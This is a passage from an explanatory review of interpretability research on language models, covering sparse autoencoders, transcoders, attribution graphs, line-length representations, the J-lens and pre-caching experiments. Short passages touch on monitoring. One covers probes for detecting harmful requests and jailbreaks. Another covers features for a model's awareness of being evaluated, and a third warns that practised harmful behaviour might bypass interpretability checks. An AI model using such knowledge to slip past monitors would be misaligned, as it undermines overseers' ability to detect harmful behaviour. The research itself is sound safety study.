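If each hidden state is a sum of a few features from a long list, it may be possible to learn the list from many states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

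The encoder turns the hidden state $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents. Each latent has a direction, a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by $z$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most latents to zero. Some newer versions limit the number of active latents directly. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states each have 2,304 numbers. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, with a target of 80 to 320 active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature of the model.

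The latents come without labels, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual way of adding them. A language model is given texts that activate a latent to varying degrees, along with some that don't, and writes a description. A model then uses the description to estimate how strongly new texts will activate the latent. The label's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true activations. Smith and colleagues warn that a high average score can mislead, because a few latents with poor labels may be active on a large share of tokens. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

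Early sparse autoencoders trained on small models had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. There is some evidence that the latents reflect meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the features active on the same paragraphs in English and French. The overlap was larger for the last sentences than for the first, as one would expect if the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it reads. For unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was smaller at the end.

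Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as valuable for studying behaviour that matters for safety, with features for emotions such as distress and for the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. But many features are "boring", because they concern syntax or particular tokens, and even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations to interpret. The researchers tried averaging the hidden states over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, preferred the resulting features to ordinary ones as a complete description of the turn 77 percent of the time. However, they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74 percent accuracy compared with 95 percent for ordinary features, apparently because the boring details are much of what distinguishes one text from another.

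### What the autoencoders miss

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance in hidden states its reconstructions explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a figure of at least 65 percent for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and found that the unexplained share of the variance on its test prompts ranged from 6 percent at layer 0 to 53 percent at layer 22, near the end of the model.

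Much higher figures can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which is easy to reproduce. If this direction has a share $w_1$ of the total, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

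For Qwen the ratio is about 890, so $w_1$ is about 99.9 percent. With 64 active latents, the autoencoders left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained in Qwen, and 12 to 33 percent across the tested models. They still explained more of it than standard statistical compression with the same number of components.

Some error would remain even if an autoencoder found exactly the right directions. In the triangle example, the latent for feature 1 should equal 1 whether feature 1 is active alone or together with feature 2 or feature 3. For the added feature to make no difference, the encoder's weights for this latent would have to be perpendicular to both $f_2$ and $f_3$. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and with zero weights the latent could not respond to anything. An encoder made of a single matrix followed by a ReLU therefore can't solve this case, though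 a more elaborate one could.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct states well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on artificial states of 100 numbers, each state combining about 20 of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none, so recovery depends heavily on the training method.

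They also trained autoencoders on real hidden states while holding some parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Normal | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is a serious problem for the tests, but it doesn't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can satisfy this and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, which is a lot in 2,304 dimensions. In the versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder could still learn freely. The interpretability score depends only on which texts activate a latent, and the encoder alone determines that.

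Smith and colleagues tested in 2025 whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to rely on the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar data, for which they held back some datasets and some jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe on the hidden states scored above 0.999 on this data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original states also lowered its score on the unfamiliar data by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

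The latents did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests activated on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws with simpler methods too. Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders but keep them as a tool.

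The failure could mean that the autoencoder missed a feature for harmful intent that the model has. It could also mean that the model has no such feature, and that the linear probe combines many weak clues that happen to give the right answer together. In the second case, the autoencoder could be describing the model correctly, but researchers would still need another way to detect harmful requests.

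### How features affect one another

Transcoders help researchers study how a model computes its features, which a list of features at one layer doesn't show. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input. Researchers can then replace the network's neurons with the transcoder's latents, which are easier to interpret.

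Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) did this for every feed-forward network in an 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent at one layer can contribute to the outputs of later layers too. For a given prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and the normalisation scales at the values they had in the original run. What enters each latent $t$ is then a simple sum over the active latents $s$ before it:

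$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{tokens} + \text{errors} + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_s$ is the value of latent $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. A latent with a value of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5. In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow, and the arrows continue to the output logits. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for several models. The graphs include error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These nodes keep the sums correct but don't explain how the model computed the missing part.

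Because the graph holds the attention weights fixed, it doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "partially" revealing the model's steps.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that superposition is a central obstacle to more general analysis. In the triangle, a component that writes feature 1 has a connection of −0.5 to any component that reads feature 2, because the two features' directions overlap. The connection has no effect on a prompt where the first component is inactive. But someone reading the weights alone can't easily tell such accidental connections from the ones the model uses.

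### A quantity with no word: the length of a line

Much of the text that models learn from, such as emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To continue it, a model must predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines have up to 50 characters, the current one has 42, and the next word would be "aluminum" followed by a full stop. This needs ten characters including the space, but only eight are left, so Haiku predicts a line break.

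The model reads tokens, so it never receives a character count. An attribution graph showed latents that were active at certain positions in a line, including one for about 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65. There is no word for either range. The researchers found ten such latents, with ranges that got wider further along the line. Usually two or three were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a more precise position.

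The ten latents were points along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, partly like a helix. Moving the state to another position on this curve changed where the model broke the line.

Storing the count along a straight line would take only one dimension, but either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart or the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between the two, but it causes interference. The cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further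 apart still. This rise and fall appears whenever one fits a long sequence of distinguishable points into a few dimensions.

The curve also makes it easy to compare two quantities. Suppose that the model stored both the count $c$ and the line width $k$ as points on a circle, moving 2 degrees for each character. The dot product of the two points is then

$$\cos\left(2^\circ \times (k - c)\right)$$

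which is highest when the line is full. If an attention head first rotates the count forward by 16 degrees, the dot product is highest when eight characters remain. It is 1 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, and also for a count of 72 and a width of 80. With 30 characters left, it is only 0.72. Numbers on a straight line don't allow this, because their product just keeps growing with the count. A circle would still be too crude for the real task, since neighbouring counts would have a cosine of 0.9994, which is why more dimensions help.

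Haiku has attention heads that do something very similar. Their query and key matrices line up each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. About 90 percent of the way through the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

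This case supports unsupervised methods more strongly than the benchmark results do. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without looking at latents, and made no progress. They didn't yet know that the model represents the line width separately from the count, or that it stores the width at the line breaks. But the latents also made the mechanism look more complicated than it was, by splitting one curve into ten pieces with many connections, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The latents were also hard to label. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only in tests on artificial text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, also found cases where automatic labels failed to describe latents of this kind.

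The example is less representative of the middle layers than it may seem, because Haiku computes the character count almost entirely in its first few layers. Researchers could also draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to vary. Nobody knows how many features in the middle layers form curves for quantities no one has thought to test.

### Whether the nameable features are enough

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the two views by passing the direction of each latent through the J-lens. If a few tokens score far above the rest, the latent may belong to the J-space. One latent for numerical limits gave "limits", "Limit" and the same word in other languages, although the model was not about to output any of them. Most latents didn't match any small set of tokens. The share that did, excluding latents that simply promote the next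 word, peaked across layers at about 15 percent. Typical latents outside the J-space responded to the loop variable in a piece of code, the first digit of a page range, or section headers in academic papers.

The 15 percent figure is rough. It depends on the cutoff, and the J-lens detects only concepts that fit in one token, so some of the other latents may stand for concepts that take a phrase to express. Counting latents can also be misleading, since a single quantity such as line position may account for ten of them. The two methods do agree in one respect, which is that in the early part of the workspace region, the next feed-forward network amplified the latents that best matched the J-space even more than the J-lens vectors themselves. Gurnee's team takes this as a sign that such latents may be closer to the real contents of the working memory.

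For some purposes, the nameable features may be enough. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tried to make four models mention topics such as coffee, chess or New York. Editing states with the logit lens generally worked better than editing them with sparse autoencoders, whose features were often mislabelled. But the topics were all words or short phrases, which favours the logit lens because it is based on the vocabulary.

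A complete account of the model would have to include the bookkeeping features, because predicting line breaks and page numbers is part of what the model does. It is less clear whether we can ignore them when looking for reasoning or bad intentions. The J-space study warns that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line wrapping does. We also can't assume that everything outside the J-space is bookkeeping, because the examples come from latents that autoencoders found, and in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders mostly missed the rare features. A rare feature could easily matter more to someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour than a common one for section headers.

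## What the next-token distribution leaves out

A concept such as "basketball" can be present in a middle layer without visibly affecting the next token. The first of the three disputes is about how much of the middle layers' content is like this. One reason to expect a good deal of it is that training shapes these layers to help predict later tokens as well as the next one.

### What training asks of each layer

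During training, a model predicts the next token at every position of a text, and the training procedure lowers the average error. A small change to a middle state would affect the prediction at its own position, but also later predictions, because later positions read the state through attention. If $E_{t'}$ is the error at position $t'$ and $T$ is the number of predictions, the gradient at the state after layer $\ell$ is

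$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\frac{\partial E_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) divides the training signal at each position into two kinds of term. The term with $t'=t$ trains the model to predict the next token, and the other terms train it to prepare information for later positions. Only the unembedding matrix uses the state after the last layer, so that state receives only the first kind of term. In a text with 100 predictions, 91 errors contribute to the gradient at a middle-layer state in the tenth position, but only one contributes at the state after the last layer in the same position.

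As depth increases, later positions have fewer remaining layers in which to read a state. In a 32-layer model, they can read the state after layer 10 in any of the next 22 layers, but the state after layer 31 only in layer 32. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions had little effect on later predictions.

A feature can also appear at a position where it helps no current or later prediction. The model uses the same weights at every position, so weights trained to compute a feature where it helps tend to compute it elsewhere too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing.

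### Where the information is lost

The next-token distribution itself leaves out very little of the last hidden state. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits:

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot\text{norm}(h_L)$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the two tokens' unembedding rows. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for the normalised state. A state in gpt-oss has 2,880 numbers and the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so there are far more equations than unknowns. These equations determine the normalised state as long as the rows differ in enough directions. They can't recover what the normalisation removes, such as the state's length, or anything too small to survive rounding.

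The toy model from the first section doesn't meet this condition. Its rows for "cat", "dog" and "sat" lie on one line, so the probabilities determine only the difference between the state's two numbers, and (1, 0.5) gives the same distribution as (2, 1.5). If we add a fourth token, "ran", with the row (1, −1), the state (1, 0.5) gives "cat" a probability of 0.455, "dog" 0.167 and "ran" 0.102. For a state $(x, y)$, the log ratio of "cat" to "dog" is $2x - 2y = 1$, and that of "cat" to "ran" is $x + y = 1.5$. The only state that satisfies both equations is (1, 0.5).

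If a middle state contains information that we can't recover from the next-token distribution, the later layers must have removed it at that position. Attention may have copied it to a later position first, where it can still affect the output.

Software discards much more information when it picks a token. One token out of 201,088 conveys at most 17.6 bits, so the text a model writes reveals far less than its distributions do. The model has more than the text to work from, because at the next position it can still read the middle states of all earlier positions through attention. Nothing reads the last state again, so it affects later positions only through the chosen token.

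Information can be recoverable from the next-token distribution without being visible in it. If "orange" has a probability of one in a million where we would expect one in ten million, the distribution contains some information about oranges, but nobody looking at the likely tokens would notice it. Most of the evidence on what the distribution leaves out concerns content that is missing from the likely tokens but may still be recoverable from the full distribution.

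### Facts and words for later

The lookup of facts about Michael Jordan is a simple case. Nanda describes the mechanism in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, based on earlier studies of how models recall facts. At "Jordan", the model combines the identity of the current token with that of the previous one, "Michael". This combination works as a key that prompts the feed-forward networks to add stored facts about the player. If the text continues with "plays the sport of", the model later retrieves "basketball" from the "Jordan" position.

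The fact that a person plays basketball can help predict the token after their name, even if that token is unlikely to be "basketball", because a verb like "scored" is more likely after a player's name than after a politician's.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a single hidden state predicts tokens beyond the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, at the same layer. They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model would predict "York". The method worked best when the unrelated prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to draw out information about later tokens.

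This version matched GPT-J's own prediction for the token after next 48.4 percent of the time. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where it was more than twice the accuracy of guessing from common word pairs. With ordinary written prompts, the best accuracy was 20.8 percent.

The higher figure overstates how much the state contains about later tokens, because the model also received the token in between, and "York" is easy to guess after "New". A linear map given only the hidden state reached 29.2 percent. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. And to predict "New" here, a model needs to represent New York City, which is enough to predict "York" too. The result therefore shows that middle states contain information about later tokens, but not that the model computed it to help predict those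 tokens.

### Planned rhymes

Rhymes are a harder test because the rhyming word comes several tokens later and the words before it can vary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) revisits a finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues about Claude Haiku 3.5. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku represented possible rhymes for the end of the next line, such as "rabbit", before it had written any of that line.

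In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping the "fight" direction for "light" made the line end in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Nanda regards this as evidence that the model stores the final word and also works out which word would lead up to it.

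The swap applied at every position, so it doesn't show where the model stores the plan. Fraser-Taliente's team tested a single position in Claude Opus 4.6, using the carrot line. They had a verbaliser describe the hidden state at the line break, and the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". A second model converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and the team added the difference between them to that hidden state.

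With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or have been converted imperfectly.

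Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit shows only that the state at the line break can influence a word near the end of the next line. That influence could equally come from a changed topic or a changed rhyme. "Light" rhymes with "night", so the swap in Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence for a plan that takes the rhyme into account, although it is a single example.

Even a plan for a later word could help a model predict the next token. Poets choose the opening words of a line with its ending in mind, so a model that has guessed the ending can predict the opening better. Training on next-token prediction alone might therefore be enough to teach a model to guess the ending.

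### Concepts held while copying

When the next token is nearly certain, a concept in the middle layers is much less likely to be there to help predict it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens partway through "crookedly", after the token "ook". Over a range of layers, the lens's top word was "orange", sometimes with "lemon" ranked just below it. At other layers, the lens gave words about the task, such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, it gave "edly", the next token.

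In another version, the model had to compute 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the lens gave "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" in successively later layers, and then switched to "edly" as before. In a third version, the model had to count the characters in each line of a passage as it processed the text. After a line of 40 characters, the lens gave "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

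Without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens. With one, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. An instruction to ignore the concept also made it appear, though less often. This suggests that mentioning a concept is enough to activate it, which would be a simpler explanation for the fruit. Further tests partly support this, since a bare mention could work almost as well as an instruction to focus. However, a mention can't explain "seven", because that number was not in the prompt and the model had to calculate it.

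The same study also tested whether a question changes what the model represents while reading. The model read the same passage after being asked either for the passage's next word or when its events took place. "Past" appeared in the lens during the passage only after the question about time. The passage was identical, so the difference must come from what the model would have to answer later. The model's next-word predictions still matched the tense, so it used the tense even when the lens didn't show it.

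These results show that middle states contain information a reader could not find among the likely next tokens, but not that this information is gone by the last layer. "Orange" could still be represented there, with too small an effect on the logits to put it near the top of the list. A probe on the last state could test this. If the probe could still detect which fruit or number the middle layers had represented, the distribution would contain that information too.

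### Better results from before the last layer

Studies of text classification give indirect evidence about what the next-token distribution leaves out. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skean and others found middle layers can outperform the last one by up to 10 percent on tasks other than predicting text. A common explanation is that the last layers specialise too much in predicting the next token.

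A middle layer can give better results than the last layer even if the last layer has lost nothing. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) compared several ways of using hidden states averaged over all positions of a text. The table shows the percentage of bank customers' questions that each method sorted correctly into 77 types.

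| Model | Last layer | Best single layer | Last layer with a trained network | All layers with a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 61.2 | 66.7 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 62.2 | 72.3 | 87.5 | 92.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.3 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 92.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, the best single layer beat the last by 23 points. But a small neural network trained on the last layer's states did better than the best single layer did without such a network. The same was true in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and classification task. So most of what the last layer seemed to lack was still there but harder to read. Combining all layers raised the scores further, which could mean that the last layer had lost something, or just that the task is easier to learn from more inputs.

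The model's confidence can also become less accurate towards the end. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, studied calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They gave models multiple-choice questions in many languages, took the model's final answer, and used the logit lens to find the probability of that answer at each layer. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

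$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If all the answers were in one group with an average confidence of 80 percent, and 60 percent of them were right, the error would be 20 percent.

At the last layer of LLaMA3, the error was 4.6 percent in English and averaged 23.1 percent in the other languages. In English, it fell steadily up to the last layer. In many other languages, it was lowest at layer 24 of 32 or later, then rose again towards the end. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all eight model families they tested. They suggest that the final layers adapt to English output because training concentrates on English, and that this makes the models' confidence less reliable in other languages.

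Better calibration in an earlier layer doesn't necessarily mean that later layers lose information. A model that was right 40 percent of the time and always gave a confidence of 40 percent would have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An earlier layer could therefore score better just because its probabilities are closer to the average accuracy. The best-scoring layers are also at least three quarters of the way through the model, so the result applies to the last quarter rather than to the middle layers as a whole.

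### Preparation or by-product

The features that best predict the next token may also happen to be useful at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes features for later use even if they don't help predict the next token.

To separate the two, they trained models "myopically". An error at one position could still change how the model used the states of earlier positions, but could not change those states to make them more useful. In terms of the gradient above, this keeps only the term with $t'=t$. They then compared a myopic GPT-2 of 124 million parameters with a normal one:

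| Training | Error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the error by 2.05 in the normal model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore kept 94 percent of the benefit, even though its states were not trained to help later positions. In a further test, a model was trained only to predict the next token but could read earlier states from the normal model. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to reduce the normal model's accuracy on the next token very little.

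Transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. Wu and colleagues built a task in which the answer at some positions was a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs. A two-layer model did well only if it computed each sine when the input arrived, before any answer needed it. Normal models learned to do this, while myopic ones did little better than always answering zero.

The evidence from ordinary text has limits. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves few later tokens for preparation to help with. The myopic GPT-2 did better than the normal one at the start of a text, then fell behind as the context grew. Myopic training also hurt performance more in larger models, up to the largest tested, Pythia 2.8B. Training for these larger models started from normally trained weights, so some features from the original training may have survived and made the harm look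 smaller than it is.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the error was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well in both, so the models could learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Myopic training does rule out a certain kind of two-step computation. For example, the myopic models failed to learn to find which token most often follows "A". One layer can mark every position that comes after an "A", and a later layer can count the tokens at the marked positions. But if the mark doesn't help to predict the next token at any position, myopic training doesn't push the model to produce it.

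In the same study, a model trained on the board game Othello represented squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, though less well than those that did. The researchers traced these representations back through training and found no measurable contribution from direct pressure to predict the next move. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and the estimates for circuit sharing were higher. Similarly, the model may look up "basketball" at "Jordan" partly because the same weights have to look up facts at positions where the next prediction depends on them.

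Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 the team removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and compared the effects on later predictions with the effect on the next one. If $D_{t'}$ is how much the prediction at position $t'$ changes, measured by KL divergence, the ratio is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{t'>t} D_{t'}}{D_t}$$

A feature with a high $Q$ matters mostly to later predictions. Such features were less useful than others for predicting tokens up to five places ahead with a linear map. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result weakens the case for planning in findings like those of *Future Lens*, which also concern the next few tokens. It is less relevant to facts like "basketball", because a fact that may be needed at any point in the text, or never, helps little in predicting the token exactly three places ahead.

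If a hidden state has to serve both the present prediction and later ones, the two uses may compete, and separating them should help. Monea and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra position after every token and having the model make its prediction there. Later positions could always read the states at the original tokens, but could read those at the extra positions only from a short distance. A comparison model also had the extra positions but used them for both purposes. The table gives the error on held-out text.

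| Parameters | Standard | Extra positions, both purposes | Extra positions, separate purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

Separation helped at every size, which suggests that ordinary models prepare for later positions and predict the current token less accurately as a result. The gain from separation itself, the difference between the last two columns, stayed at about 0.02. The total improvement grew with size because the extra computation helped larger models more. Wu and colleagues also found an effect of 0.02 for GPT-2, but the two experiments differ too much for the match to mean much. On text from other sources, separation mattered more and accounted for more than half of the improvement at four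 of the five sizes.

A model may prepare a lot for later tokens even if doing so barely worsens its prediction of the next one. If the residual stream has directions to spare, the model can store information for later without disturbing the present prediction. For example, a concept like "orange" could be present while the model copies a sentence, with almost no effect on the copying.

### What would settle it

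Researchers could test part of this question in existing models by removing the concept "basketball" at "Jordan", or "fight" at the start of the line, and calculating $Q$ for that concept. If only later predictions changed, the prediction at that position would not depend on the concept. The test would not show why the model computes the concept there, because circuit sharing could produce the same result as pre-caching.

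Finding the cause would require training a large model myopically from the start, on long texts, and looking for the same content in its middle layers. If the model still represented "fight" at the start of the line, predicting the next token would be enough to explain the plan. If only a normally trained model did, the plan would depend on training for later positions. To study circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues give the model separate weights for the earlier and later parts of a text, so that a feature learned in the later part can't appear in the earlier part merely because the weights are the same. So far they have used this method only on small models. Concepts held while copying would be harder to study this way, because the model would also have to follow instructions well enough to hold one at all.

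## Whether what is read in the middle causes the answer, and in which models

If a lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of a model that then answers "8", the model may have used that concept to reach its answer, but the reading alone doesn't establish this. A model could store a concept twice, as two numbers *x* and *y* that always match, while later layers use only *x*. A probe that reads *y* would always be right, but changing *y* would never change the answer. A concept can go unused like this because the same weights compute it even at positions where it isn't needed, because later positions have already copied it, or because the model reaches the answer in a different way.

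To test whether a concept affects the answer, researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes to match. The coordinate swap, which turned "Soccer" into "Rugby" in an earlier example, exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in a hidden state and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. This is a stricter test than an ablation, because damaging the model can make a right answer wrong but is unlikely to produce the right answer to a different question.

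### Swapping a spider for an ant

One prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant" at every position, the top prediction changed from "8" to "6".

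They then tested 50 factual prompts of this kind, called two-hop prompts because the model needs one fact to find the next. They swapped each true intermediate for a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the model's top prediction became the correct answer for the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

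The method also worked when the model had to make a decision. The model was given a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Exchanging these directions between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both. Nanda, in one of three commentaries on the study that Anthropic invited, calls this example particularly compelling because a model that was only predicting the next token would not need to represent "switch" at the final full stop.

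Other directions that represent the same intermediate might change the answer equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate without using the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that hinted at the same intermediate in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split each probe into a J-space part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the new answer across 90 prompts.

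| What they swapped | New answer became the top prediction |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space contents held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest of the probe works mostly through the J-space. Later layers apparently use that part of the probe to write the new concept into the J-space, and most of the effect disappeared when the researchers prevented this.

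Part of the J-space's advantage comes from how the lens selects directions. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show that the lens favours "coherent" features. These are roughly directions along which small changes grow as they pass through the model, and do so similarly across contexts. They tested the theory on a small transformer and on an ideal statistical predictor for the same artificial task. Directions chosen this way should be influential in many networks, with or without a working memory, but influence alone wouldn't explain why the answer for an ant is 6.

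### Whether "France" already contains "Paris"

Even a successful swap might not show that the model reasons in two steps. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could first work out that the country is France and then look up its capital. Nanda describes an alternative in which the model handles both parts of the question in parallel. Champagne suggests something French, the word "capital" suggests a capital city, and the two together give Paris.

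A small example shows how this could produce a misleading result. Take four perpendicular directions of length 1: *f* for being French, *c* for being Chinese, *n* for being a country and *k* for being a capital. Let the vectors for the four places be

$$\text{France} = f+n, \quad \text{China} = c+n, \quad \text{Paris} = f+k, \quad \text{Beijing} = c+k$$

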